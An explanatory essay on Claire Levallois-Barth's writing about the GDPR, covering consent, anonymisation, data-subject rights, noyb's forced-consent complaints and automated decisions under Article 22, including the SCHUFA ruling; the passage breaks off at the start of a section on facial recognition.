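# Claire Levallois-Barth on the GDPR, consent and the rights of data subjects

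## The author, the law and her writing before the GDPR

Claire Levallois-Barth is a French legal scholar who writes about the protection of personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Much of her work concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the personal data law that the EU adopted in April 2016 and that has applied since 25 May 2018. She holds a doctorate in law and, according to the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles (2016), coordinates that research chair, known in English as Values and Policies of Personal Information (VP-IP). Institut Mines-Télécom, a French group of public engineering and management schools, opened the chair in April 2013.

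Levallois-Barth taught law for years at Télécom Paris, one of the group's schools, and an older biography from Chaire C3S, a sister chair on connected cars and cybersecurity, still lists her there. She has since moved to IMT Atlantique in Nantes, another of the group's schools, where the VP-IP chair's *Research Team* page lists her as associate professor of law. By April 2025, when the VP-IP chair published the brochure *Données, identités et confiance à l'ère numérique* (2025), IMT Atlantique was running the chair and Levallois-Barth was its holder.

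### The chair and its sponsors

At the chair, Levallois-Barth covers law, Maryline Laurent computer science, Patrick Waelbroeck economics and Pierre-Antoine Chardel philosophy. Its sponsors are companies, many of which handle personal data on a very large scale. Its *Partners* page lists three founding sponsors: the bank BNP Paribas, the software company Dassault Systèmes and Imprimerie Nationale (now IN Groupe), which produces France's identity documents. BNP Paribas and Dassault Systèmes left in 2022. The telecoms operator Orange joined in 2014 and the hosting company Clever Cloud in 2024. Between 2014 and 2020, the geolocation firm Deveryware, the luxury group LVMH, the IT company Sopra Steria and the search engine Qwant each sponsored the chair for a year or more. The Catholic University of Louvain became an academic partner in 2021.

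The CNIL, the French data protection authority, also takes part as a "qualified partner", alongside companies it has the power to fine. The chair's website listed four partners in autumn 2025: IN Groupe, Orange, Clever Cloud and the CNIL.

These ties bear on the independence of her work. The chair's brochure offers sponsors a say in the choice of case studies, privileged access to results, a better public image and a tax reduction worth 60% of what they give. An IN Groupe executive, Romain Galesne-Fontaine, chaired the steering committee in 2020, and digital identity, which is IN Groupe's business, is the first of the chair's research themes. In the chair's press kit, *Dossier de presse* (2021), BNP Paribas describes its customers' data as a "double opportunity", partly because the bank could offer shops aggregate information about how their own customers behave. Levallois-Barth writes in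 the same document that the chair aims to demonstrate that protecting personal information benefits society, companies as well as citizens. Trying to demonstrate a benefit is not quite the same as testing whether it exists, so her statements that privacy is good for business deserve more caution than her readings of legal texts, which anyone can check against the law. The chair does state in its publication list that the articles are the responsibility only of the people who wrote them, not of the chair or its partners.

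### From the act of 1978 to the GDPR

France legislated early, with its Information Technology and Liberties Act of 1978 (*loi Informatique et Libertés*), which regulated files about people and created the CNIL to enforce the rules. In 1995 the EU adopted Directive 95/46/EC, which required every member state to write similar rules into national law. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2012, this time as a regulation, which binds people and companies directly without a national act. After four years of negotiation and heavy lobbying, the proposal became the GDPR.

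A year before the GDPR applied, Levallois-Barth (2017), in *Personal data*, explained to a general professional readership what would change. Her main message was that the regulation's 99 articles largely keep the principles of the 1978 act. The differences she stressed were in scope and enforcement. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. She named Google and Facebook as the kind of company legislators had in mind. The GDPR raised the maximum fine the CNIL could impose from 3 million euros to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Companies would also have to be able to prove their compliance, a duty known as accountability.

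Two details of the article are now out of date. She expected France to repeal much of the 1978 act, but Parliament kept it and rewrote it to fit the GDPR from 2018 onwards. She also listed Privacy Shield as a lawful way to send data from the EU to the United States. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, and the Commission adopted a successor three years later.

### The principles, applied to an electricity meter

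The GDPR assigns duties by role. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and the data subject is the person whom the data concern. Levallois-Barth (2014) used the smart electricity meter to explain data protection rules in *Données personnelles*, a set of slides on smart cities. The company that runs the grid or sends the bill is a controller, and a hosting firm that stores its readings is a processor. The data subjects include the subscriber and everyone else in the home, because consumption figures can reveal how many people live there, their habits and which appliances they own.

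Four principles govern what the company may do with those figures. Under purpose limitation, it must set a specific and legitimate purpose before it collects anything. Minimisation limits it to the data this purpose requires. Under storage limitation, it must delete the data or irreversibly anonymise them once the purpose no longer requires them. The security principle requires it to keep the data from anyone without authority to see them.

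The slides show that the purpose determines which data may be collected from a single meter and how long they may be kept. The grid operator can locate a fault without monitoring anyone's consumption, because the meter also records voltage changes and power cuts. Once it has found the weak stretch, it may collect the load curve (a record of consumption over time) to see which points need reinforcing, and may keep it until it has fixed the problem and planned the works. Billing requires less detail. The CNIL considered one reading a day sufficient for a standard contract, and the supplier may keep the readings for as long as the customer can dispute the bill. An insulation company that wants the same figures should keep them only until it has finished the job.

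In this example, nobody can tell whether a daily reading is excessive, or whether a year is too long to keep it, without knowing what the reading is for. If the controller states the purpose vaguely, the limits on what it may collect and how long it may keep the data become vague too.

Each use also needs a legal basis, one of six grounds that make processing lawful. A French decree of August 2010 obliged grid operators to install smart meters, so the legal basis for the installation is a legal obligation. For the quarterly bill, it is the customer's contract. The CNIL called for the customer's consent only for extras, such as services from other firms.

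On security, Levallois-Barth mentioned certification of the meters by the national cybersecurity agency and a log of every connection to the servers. As an example of what can go wrong, she cited a "famous operator" and 1.3 million prospective customers. She did not name the operator, but the number matches a data theft that Orange had disclosed earlier that month. Orange became a sponsor of the chair in the same year. Her audience almost certainly recognised the reference, so the omission is weak evidence that she was deferring to Orange, though it does show the kind of awkwardness sponsorship can cause.

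### Why big data strains the principles

In the meter example, the controller knows its purpose before it collects data. In large-scale data analysis, the analyst often gathers as much as possible, searches for correlations that nobody predicted, and only then finds a use for them. Suppose that a supplier stores detailed load curves from a million homes and discovers years later that certain patterns indicate illness or the loss of a job. It could not have announced that purpose at the start or limited collection to the relevant data, because nobody knew which data were relevant. The possibility of some future discovery is also a reason never to delete anything.

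In the title of a July 2013 article, "Big data et protection des données personnelles : un défi (quasi) impossible ?", Levallois-Barth asked whether protecting personal data in the age of big data is a "(nearly) impossible" challenge. The three-page article appeared in issue 169 of *Télécom*, the Télécom ParisTech alumni magazine. The whole issue was about big data, and her colleague Waelbroeck (2013) covered the economic side in *Enjeux économiques du Big data*. Four years later, Levallois-Barth cited her article as the reference for the GDPR's "well-known key principles".

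Public bodies raised the same concern in the years that followed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in *Avis n° 7/2015* (2015) about mass collection and the reuse of data for unforeseen purposes. In its guidelines on big data, the Conseil de l'Europe (Council of Europe) said that the principles of minimisation, purpose limitation, transparency, and free, specific and informed consent may be hard to apply to big data.

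Despite this strain, the GDPR still allows a good deal of large-scale analysis. A controller may reuse data for a new purpose that is compatible with the first one, and the GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the controller adds safeguards. A supplier could fairly easily justify studying load curves to forecast national demand, but it would struggle to justify selling its guesses about customers' health to an insurer. The GDPR is most restrictive when the results of an analysis are applied to particular people.

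### How far the definition of personal data reaches

All these duties apply only to personal data. In her 2017 article, Levallois-Barth reads the definition broadly. It covers names, identification numbers, location data and details of someone's physical, genetic, economic or social identity. To decide whether a person is identifiable, one must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including those available to someone other than the organisation that holds the data. She concludes that any information counts if one can relate it to an individual "however tenuously", even without learning who that individual is. A meter's serial number, for example, means nothing to a passer-by, but the supplier can match it to an address.

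"Reasonably likely" sets a threshold, while "however tenuously" suggests that almost any link is enough. Her 2014 slides may help to explain the second phrase. They follow the French act as it then stood, which covered all the means that the controller "or any other person" had or could obtain, and did not mention reasonableness. Her 2017 summary is closer to that older French wording than to the GDPR sentence it interprets.

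The GDPR does not apply to data that an organisation has made anonymous, but in 2017 Levallois-Barth called irreversible anonymisation "no easy task". In a footnote, she cited an article that she and Laurent had published in *Télécom* in October 2015, "La difficile anonymisation des données personnelles" ("The difficult anonymisation of personal data").

Deleting names does not make data anonymous, because the remaining details can identify a person in combination. If only one 75-year-old woman lives in a street, anyone who knows her age and address can find her row in a medical table and read her diagnosis. Longer records are easier to identify, since each additional entry makes a person's history more distinctive. In the best-known case, Netflix released its customers' film ratings with numbers in place of names, and the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov re-identified some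 of the customers by comparing the ratings with reviews on IMDb. They calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong.

The Groupe de travail «Article 29» (the Article 29 Working Party), which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in 2014 that anonymisation must irreversibly prevent identification. It tested each technique by asking whether someone could still single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something new about them. No technique it examined passed all three tests with certainty. The Working Party also acknowledged that a dataset stripped of enough detail to be safe may no longer be useful for its intended purpose.

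France's highest administrative court applied similar reasoning in February 2017. The advertising company JCDecaux wanted to measure pedestrian traffic in the La Défense business district by collecting and scrambling identifiers from passing phones. The court upheld the CNIL's refusal to allow this. As the law firm CMS explains in *L'anonymisation des données personnelles devant le Conseil d'Etat*, the company wanted to know when the same person came back, which required linking two records about that person and was therefore incompatible with anonymity. The method also left the company able to identify people.

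### The SRB ruling of 2025

JCDecaux's proposal resembles pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes while someone keeps the means of reversing the process. Levallois-Barth's 2017 reading seems to imply that coded data remain personal, whoever holds them, as long as the key exists. The EU Court of Justice addressed that question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under a resolution scheme, and Banco Santander bought it for one euro. The SRB later invited Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the list that matched them. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor agreed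 with them, the EU's General Court sided with the SRB, and the Supervisor appealed. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

The Court of Justice held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, which fits a broad reading like hers. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, even by cross-checking other sources, the data may not be personal for that recipient. They remain personal for the organisation that holds the key. That organisation must therefore tell people at the time of collection who will receive their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

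The phrase "however tenuously" is therefore too strong if it means that a key held by one organisation makes the data personal for all the others. One must still count means of identification outside the holder's own files, but only those the holder could realistically use. A grid operator that sends coded load curves to a university laboratory still has to tell its customers about the laboratory. Whether the GDPR binds the laboratory depends on how easily its staff could match the curves to homes, and the Netflix case suggests that this may not be very hard with such detailed records.

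## Consent and individual rights in her 2017 and 2018 explanations of the GDPR

In her June 2017 article, Levallois-Barth sorted the contents of the GDPR under two headings, "Continuity" and "Change". She put consent under continuity, along with the basic principles, the special treatment of sensitive data and most individual rights (information, access, correction, erasure and objection). The changes she listed were removal of links, portability, the protection of children, new duties for processors and the duty to report data breaches. A company must report a breach to the CNIL within 72 hours, and must tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

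The division helped companies that already obeyed the 1978 act see how much work they had left. But two entries need qualifying, because the GDPR did change the wording on consent, and EU law already gave people a way to have links removed.

The Belgian legal scholar Yves Poullet (2019) points out in *Consentement et RGPD* that consent as a general legal basis is also more recent than data protection law. Neither the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 nor the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 gave it that role. The EU directive of 1995 defined consent and put it first in the list of legal bases. (France was a partial exception, since its 1978 act required a person's express agreement before anyone stored data on, for example, their political opinions.) The continuity Levallois-Barth describes therefore dates mostly from 1995.

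### The four conditions of consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Levallois-Barth quotes this definition but, unlike Poullet, doesn't explain each adjective. A form from an electricity supplier can illustrate how consent can fail to meet each condition.

If an electricity supplier will not connect a home unless the householder lets it sell the consumption data to an insulation company, the householder's consent is not free, because refusing means going without electricity. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, authorities must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. It is also doubtful that consent is free when one side has much more power than the other. The European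 data protection authorities gave employers and public bodies as examples, and Poullet finds it surprising that they did not add dominant online platforms. He accepts that a company may offer some advantage to customers who agree, as long as refusing does not cost disproportionately more.

Consent given with a single tick for demand forecasts, advertising and resale is not specific, because each purpose needs its own consent. The dating app Grindr made this mistake by asking users to accept its whole privacy policy instead of asking whether it could share their data with advertisers. It was eventually fined 5.8 million euros in Norway, according to noyb, an Austrian association that brings privacy complaints and helped bring this one.

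If the form mentions only "partners" who will "improve your experience", the consent is not informed. The householder must know at least who the controller is and what it will do with the data. Poullet notes that the French version of the GDPR uses *éclairé* (enlightened) where the English has "informed". He considers the French word more demanding, since a person can receive a lot of information without understanding it.

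Finally, a notice that treats continued use of the supplier's website as agreement is not unambiguous. People continue for all sorts of reasons.

Google's account set-up on Android phones failed three of the conditions. The CNIL inspected it in September 2018 and fined Google 50 million euros the following January. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, republished the decision as *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019). Google did not properly inform users, because it had scattered the explanation of personalised advertising over several documents, and some details took five or six actions to reach. The setting for personalised advertising was behind a "More options" button and already ticked, so consent was not unambiguous. Consent was also not specific, because users had to agree to everything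 in the privacy policy at once to create an account.

Her summary omits two further conditions in Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The controller must be able to prove that the person consented, and people must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the person can then demand erasure if the controller has no other legal basis. In June 2023 the CNIL fined the advertising company Criteo 40 million euros after a complaint that people had no adequate way to withdraw consent. It found that the company could not prove it had obtained valid consent.

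### Pre-ticked boxes and the Planet49 ruling

Levallois-Barth added in brackets that the definition "rules out pre-ticked boxes!". Someone who leaves a tick in place may agree or may never have noticed it, and the company cannot tell which. The GDPR's preamble explicitly excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent, in a passage that the website Deceptive Design reproduces in *GDPR Recital 32*.

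The EU Court of Justice confirmed her reading on 1 October 2019. The German company Planet49 had run an online lottery in 2013 with two boxes on the entry page. Players had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them, to take part. The second, which allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising, was already ticked. A federation of German consumer organisations sued. Advocate General Szpunar (2019) advised the Court in *Planet49 GmbH v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent, and the Court agreed.

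It reached that result under the 1995 directive as well as the GDPR. Pre-ticked boxes had therefore been invalid long before the new definition, although many websites used them. This supports her decision to classify consent as a point of continuity, even though she presented the ban as a consequence of how the GDPR "now" defines consent.

Planet49 appeared to make entry to the lottery conditional on consent to advertising. The German court had not asked whether such consent is free, and the Court left this harder question open. In *Consent*, Poullet (2022) draws attention to this gap. In 2018, noyb had raised the same issue against much larger companies.

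### One legal basis among several

According to the 2017 article, a company can either seek consent or rely on another ground, such as a legal obligation or a contract. The remaining grounds in Article 6 are someone's vital interests, a public task, and the controller's legitimate interests where the person's own interests do not outweigh them.

Poullet uses an example from the European authorities, the purchase of a car, to show when each ground applies. The dealer needs the buyer's details to perform the contract, and has a legal obligation to use some of them for the car's papers. It may rely on its legitimate interests to offer servicing at affiliated garages. It needs consent only if it wants to pass the details to other firms for their own marketing. In this scheme, consent covers what a company cannot justify on another ground, which may explain why the conditions for consent are so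 strict.

Consent does not remove the other limits. The dealer breaches the principle of minimisation by collecting data that the stated purpose does not require, even if the buyer agrees. Levallois-Barth's order reflects this, since she covers purpose, minimisation and storage before consent.

### Information, access, erasure and objection

The controller must tell people how it processes their data, concisely and in plain language, without waiting for them to ask. The French legal scholar Emmanuel Netter (2020), in *À quoi sert le principe de transparence en droit des données personnelles?*, doubts that this does much for the average user, who reads privacy policies no more than insurance contracts. He thinks regulators and associations may make better use of the information. He also gives an example of disclosure that did reach the public, a tool Facebook released in January 2020 that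 listed the data other websites and apps had sent it. Many users were appalled to find their train tickets, book orders and video viewing there. Many of the companies that supplied the data had not mentioned doing so in their own policies.

The right of access lets a person obtain a copy of their data and an explanation of how the controller uses it. The controller normally has one month to respond, but enforcement takes far longer. According to noyb, the Swedish authority fined Spotify about 5 million euros in June 2023 over a complaint from 2019, and the Dutch authority fined Netflix 4.75 million euros in December 2024 in a case that began in January 2019. In 2018, a man complained that Facebook would not give him his data from an internal data warehouse. Eight years later, the Irish regulator had only reached a preliminary draft decision, with proposed fines of up to 430 million euros,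 the Law Society of Ireland reported in *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

Levallois-Barth covers correction, erasure and objection in two sentences, which make the last two rights sound broader than they are. The right to erasure applies in listed situations, for example when the controller no longer needs the data or never had a legal basis for processing them, but not where the law requires the controller to keep them. The right to object applies only to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests, and the controller may continue if it has compelling grounds. If the processing is for direct marketing, however, the controller must always stop. A customer can therefore stop an electricity supplier's advertising by objecting, but not its use of meter readings for billing.

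### Removal of links

According to the 2017 article, the GDPR "establishes for the first time" a right to removal of links to personal data. This is wrong if it means that people had no such right before. In *Google Spain*, on 13 May 2014, the Court of Justice held that under the 1995 directive a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked page may lawfully stay online. The case began with a complaint by Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction to recover his debts.

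The GDPR did add a duty to inform others about erasure requests. Under Article 17, entitled "right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')", a controller that has made data public and must erase them has to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased too. Her statement is defensible as a description of what the legislation spelled out for the first time, but she should have presented removal from search results as a continuation of earlier law.

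### Portability

The right to data portability was new in EU data protection law. It allows people to receive, in a commonly used, machine-readable format, the data they have provided to a controller and to take them to a competitor. It applies only where the processing is automated and based on consent or a contract.

In an interview with *I'MTech*, Institut Mines-Télécom's online magazine, Levallois-Barth explained why companies found this difficult. The article noted that the GDPR set no concrete procedure. She said a company therefore had to understand what the right meant "in practical terms" before working out which technical systems and internal procedures to change or create. Based on interviews with companies, she considered the two years before the GDPR applied "a very short period".

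The word "provided" illustrates her point. A customer provides an address by typing it in, but it is less obvious whether he also provides the readings that a smart meter takes every day. The European authorities said that he does, but that the right does not cover conclusions the company draws from the readings, such as a guess at how many people live in the house. Poullet would extend the right to everything a company has collected about a person, following California's privacy act of 2018.

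### The French additions of 2016

Levallois-Barth considered France's Law for a Digital Republic, of 7 October 2016, more advanced than the GDPR in some respects. The French law gave people a right to have their data removed if a company collected it when they were minors. The GDPR also allows erasure of data that online services collected from children, so the two laws differ here mainly in procedure.

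The French law lets people leave instructions on whether to keep, delete or pass on their data after they die. Levallois-Barth points out that this rule has no European equivalent, because the GDPR protects only the living. She also mentions a new duty to tell people when the government has used an algorithm to make a decision about them.

### Children and sensitive data

Her summary of the rules on children's data could mislead a reader who relied on it. She writes that if children are under 16, or under 13 in certain states, processing their data is lawful only with the consent of a parent or guardian. The text on GDPR.eu's page *Art. 8 GDPR Conditions applicable to child's consent* is much narrower, covering only online services offered directly to a child, and only where the company relies on consent. A school, for example, does not need parental consent to keep a register. The British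 regulator, the ICO, makes the same point about the UK's version of the article in *What are the rules about an ISS and consent?*. Member states may also choose any age from 13 to 16, and France chose 15 a year after her article.

Her list of sensitive data differs from Article 9 in three ways. First, she includes "identifiers of general scope such as a social security number", which Article 9 does not cover. She probably took this item from the 1995 directive, which dealt with these numbers in its article on sensitive data. The GDPR moved them to Article 87 and lets each state set the conditions. Second, she lists biometric data without saying that the GDPR treats them as sensitive only when the controller uses them to identify someone uniquely. An ordinary photograph of a face is therefore not automatically special category data. Third, she mentions sex life but not sexual orientation,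 which the GDPR names separately. In October 2026 the Norwegian authority fined the advertising company Xandr about 8.5 million euros for processing data, including data on sexual orientation, without a valid legal basis.

### The noyb complaints

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed four complaints about what it called "forced consent", against Google's Android in France, Instagram in Belgium, WhatsApp in Hamburg and Facebook in Austria. Users had to accept new terms or stop using these services. In a statement that day, noyb argued that Article 7(4) prohibits any bundling of a service with consent to data use that the service does not need. This goes further than the article's wording, which makes bundling a very important consideration but does not ban it.

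Levallois-Barth and Ivan Meseguer, a co-founder of the VP-IP chair, discussed the complaints later in 2018 in *GDPR: towards values and policies*. They cited the complaints, without assessing their legal merits, as evidence of how hard it is to protect the European model in a global digital economy. They also cited the US CLOUD Act, which gives American authorities access to data that American companies store abroad, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over which American and EU institutions questioned Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg. They wrote that those hearings took place despite Facebook's announcement that it complied with the GDPR "through an update of its forms". They defined the European model by the values in the EU treaties, such as dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and contrasted it with both "surveillance capitalism" and "dictatorial surveillance".

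The CNIL examined the French complaint together with one that the association La Quadrature du Net had brought for 10,000 people, and fined Google 50 million euros as a result. The other three complaints went to Ireland, where Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has its European headquarters. Those three took four and a half years.

Meta argued that it had not asked for consent. Just before the GDPR applied, it had rewritten its terms to make personalised advertising part of the service it owed users under contract. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* that it accepted this argument and therefore rejected the allegation of forced consent, but found that Meta had not clearly told users which legal basis it was using. Authorities in other countries objected to the finding on contracts, and in December 2022 the European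 Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator, deciding that Meta could not rely on a contract for behavioural advertising. The fines were 210 million euros for Facebook and 180 million for Instagram. The Data Protection Commission reports a similar outcome for WhatsApp in *Inquiry into WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, where the dispute concerned service improvement and security and the fine was 5.5 million euros.

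The four complaints led to fines totalling 445.5 million euros, but the three against Meta succeeded on grounds other than forced consent. Those three cases may not be over, because Healy and Hunt (2026), in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, list Meta's and WhatsApp's court actions against the board's rulings as still pending in February 2026.

### Poullet's case against relying on consent

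noyb wanted companies to obtain better consent. Poullet thinks that the GDPR gives consent too much weight in the first place. He observes that few if any of the consents people give online meet the legal conditions, because people click "I accept" mechanically to get to the service. If judges enforced the conditions strictly, hardly any consent would survive, and if they do not, the protection is illusory.

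Poullet also objects that one person's consent can affect others. He imagines a car insurer that offers a half-price policy to drivers who accept a tracking device. A driver may understand the offer perfectly and agree. But if enough good drivers do the same, the insurer no longer spreads risk across all its customers, and those who refuse or drive worse bear the cost. A court could in theory find the processing disproportionate despite the consent, but Poullet doubts that it would, because the consent makes the arrangement look legitimate.

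His remedy is "collective consent". Consumer and civil liberties associations would negotiate privacy terms with the large providers, data protection authorities would act as intermediaries, and individuals would choose only within the agreed limits. Netter reaches a similar view from contract law. People can sign a lease or a mortgage without much thought because mandatory rules protect them from the worst terms. Data protection law lacks such rules on advertising, he argues, so the CNIL has to treat a political choice about a business model as a question of whether each user ticked a box properly. If Google must provide the full service to people who leave the box empty, hardly anyone will choose tracking, and the business model will end without a decision by legislators.

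Poullet's other proposal, to treat consent as part of the contract instead of as a separate legal basis, looks weaker after the Meta cases. He recognised the danger himself in 2019, when he noted that a music platform can describe its service so broadly that profiling and advertising become "necessary" to it. Meta did much the same, and the other authorities were able to stop it because contract and consent are separate legal bases. The Court of Justice also took a strict view of contractual necessity in a separate Meta case in July 2023. That November, Meta began asking European users either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay for a subscription, which raises Poullet's original question of whether such a choice is free.

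Poullet's criticism does not contradict Levallois-Barth's account of the law. Both treat consent as one legal basis among several, and his point that consent is not sufficient fits her order of presentation. The values she and Meseguer invoked in 2018 are also collective. She and Poullet differ more in what they expect from individuals. Her 2017 article presents the reform as a way to increase trust by strengthening citizens' rights, and most of the rights it lists depend on someone reading a notice, sending a request or complaining. She does not ask there whether people will do these things, and Poullet's criticism is strongest on this point.

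But she was not confident that the reform would work. She told *I'MTech* that until the GDPR applied and the Commission had published its implementing acts, it would be "very difficult to tell whether the protection for citizens will truly be reinforced". Most of the clarification came slowly, from regulators and courts. Business Recorder reported in *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) that the Irish regulator had collected 17.5 million euros of the more than 4 billion in fines it had imposed on large technology companies since 2020, because nearly all of them had gone to court. Basic breaches of the consent rules also continue. In October 2026 the CNIL fined the retailer Fnac Darty 7 million euros over a mobile app that, according to noyb's complaint, began sharing users' data without asking them as soon as they opened it.

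## Profiling, automated decisions and facial recognition

In 2017 Levallois-Barth wrote that the GDPR "reasserted" the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or significantly affects the person. "Reasserted" is accurate, because France had banned such decisions in its act of 1978, eight years after its Council of State warned about the effect of government computers on civil liberties. The EU directive of 1995 turned the ban into a more ambiguous individual "right", and Article 22 of the GDPR kept that wording. Julien Rossi of Université Paris 8 traces this history in his contribution to Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues' *If it ain't broke, don't fix it?*, a collection of proposals for amending the GDPR published in January 2026.

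Her summary is less reliable on the scope of the right, which she says applies "in particular to profiling". Profiling means the automated evaluation or prediction of things like a person's behaviour, health or finances, and it does not trigger Article 22 on its own. A shop that profiles customers to choose which offers to email them usually makes no decision that significantly affects them, so only the GDPR's ordinary rules apply. She also leaves out the three exceptions that allow companies to automate many important decisions.

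### The French rule on government algorithms

France's 2016 Law for a Digital Republic requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm was used to make a decision about them. Levallois-Barth said this duty had no European equivalent. She was only partly right, because the GDPR already required controllers to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

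The French rule does go further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that an official makes with the help of an algorithm, which are probably much more common in government than fully automated ones. If an official relies on a computer's ranking to allocate a nursery place, the parents should receive a notice even though Article 22 does not apply. But the French rule doesn't bind private companies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes a similar duty on both sectors, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

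### Article 22, applied to a loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 5,000 euros. The bank's software gets her score from a credit agency, compares it with a threshold and rejects the application within seconds.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the data subject. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. According to the European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and actually considers the case.

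The bank may still automate the decision on one of three grounds:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- She has given explicit consent.

A bank that receives thousands of applications a day can argue more convincingly that automated decisions are necessary than a lender that receives ten. If the bank relies on consent, it will struggle to show that an applicant consented freely unless she could have asked for a human decision.

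Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand that a human intervene, and she can give her side and contest the refusal. The bank may not base the decision on special category data, such as her health records, unless she has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the bank must have suitable safeguards in place. It must also have a legal basis under Article 6 and respect the usual principles, including data minimisation.

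These safeguards may not help her much if the score is wrong, for example because the agency has confused her with someone who has the same name. An employee at the bank can see that her score is low, but not why. The agency can reply that it only calculates scores and that the bank made the decision.

### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

The German credit agency SCHUFA made that argument against a woman identified as OQ, who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and she went to court.

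Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the case gave the EU's highest court its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's application when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get the score explained, because the agency would not have to explain it and the bank generally lacks the information to do so.

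SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions for its scoring. The German court thought a provision of German law might supply one, but had serious doubts because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide that question.

The ruling is awkward for agencies because whether a score is a "decision" depends on how much weight the lender gives it, which the agency does not control and may not know. An agency whose clients treat the score as one factor among many could fall outside Article 22, even if it uses the same data and formula as an agency that Article 22 covers.

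### What an explanation must contain

In an Austrian case, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, adds that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not an intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

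The loan applicant, for example, might learn that the agency had recorded two unpaid debts and that she would have passed without them. She could then show that the debts belonged to someone else. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. SCHUFA's reply to OQ would therefore no longer be enough by itself.

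### Proposals to reform the article

Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. If it is a prohibition, a bank's first automated refusal is illegal unless an exception applies, whereas a right would let the bank continue until someone objects. In SCHUFA the judges called it "a prohibition in principle" that nobody needs to invoke individually. Rossi nevertheless considers it more likely to be a right, given the article's history and text, though he thinks the practical difference is small. After SCHUFA, his reading is hard to defend as a description of current law.

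His proposed amendment in Kloza and colleagues addresses the more practical problem of whether the human who reviews a decision can change it. Under a new fifth paragraph, an automated decision would be valid only if the person had a clear opportunity to object. Someone with the "competence and authority to understand and alter the decision" would then have to review it, and the decision would have no effect until that review was complete. Rossi calls this a light change that mostly spells out what the GDPR already implies.

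The suspension seems more significant than that. It would do little for the loan applicant, who has no loan while she waits, but someone facing an automated decision to stop their welfare benefits would keep receiving them during the review.

The European Commission proposed a different amendment in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision, which would greatly weaken the necessity test. In *Tech & Rights*, the campaign group Liberties objects to the package and cites the Dutch welfare scandal as an example of the harm automated decisions can do. Member states were still negotiating the GDPR changes in May 2026, when the Council of the European Union circulated a revised compromise text (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

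### Biometric data and the three uses of facial recognition

In I'MTech's interview *Facial recognition*, from the second half of 2020, Levallois-Barth starts from the GDPR's prohibition on processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely. She cites as a reason the threat to basic freedoms, including the freedom "to come and go anonymously".

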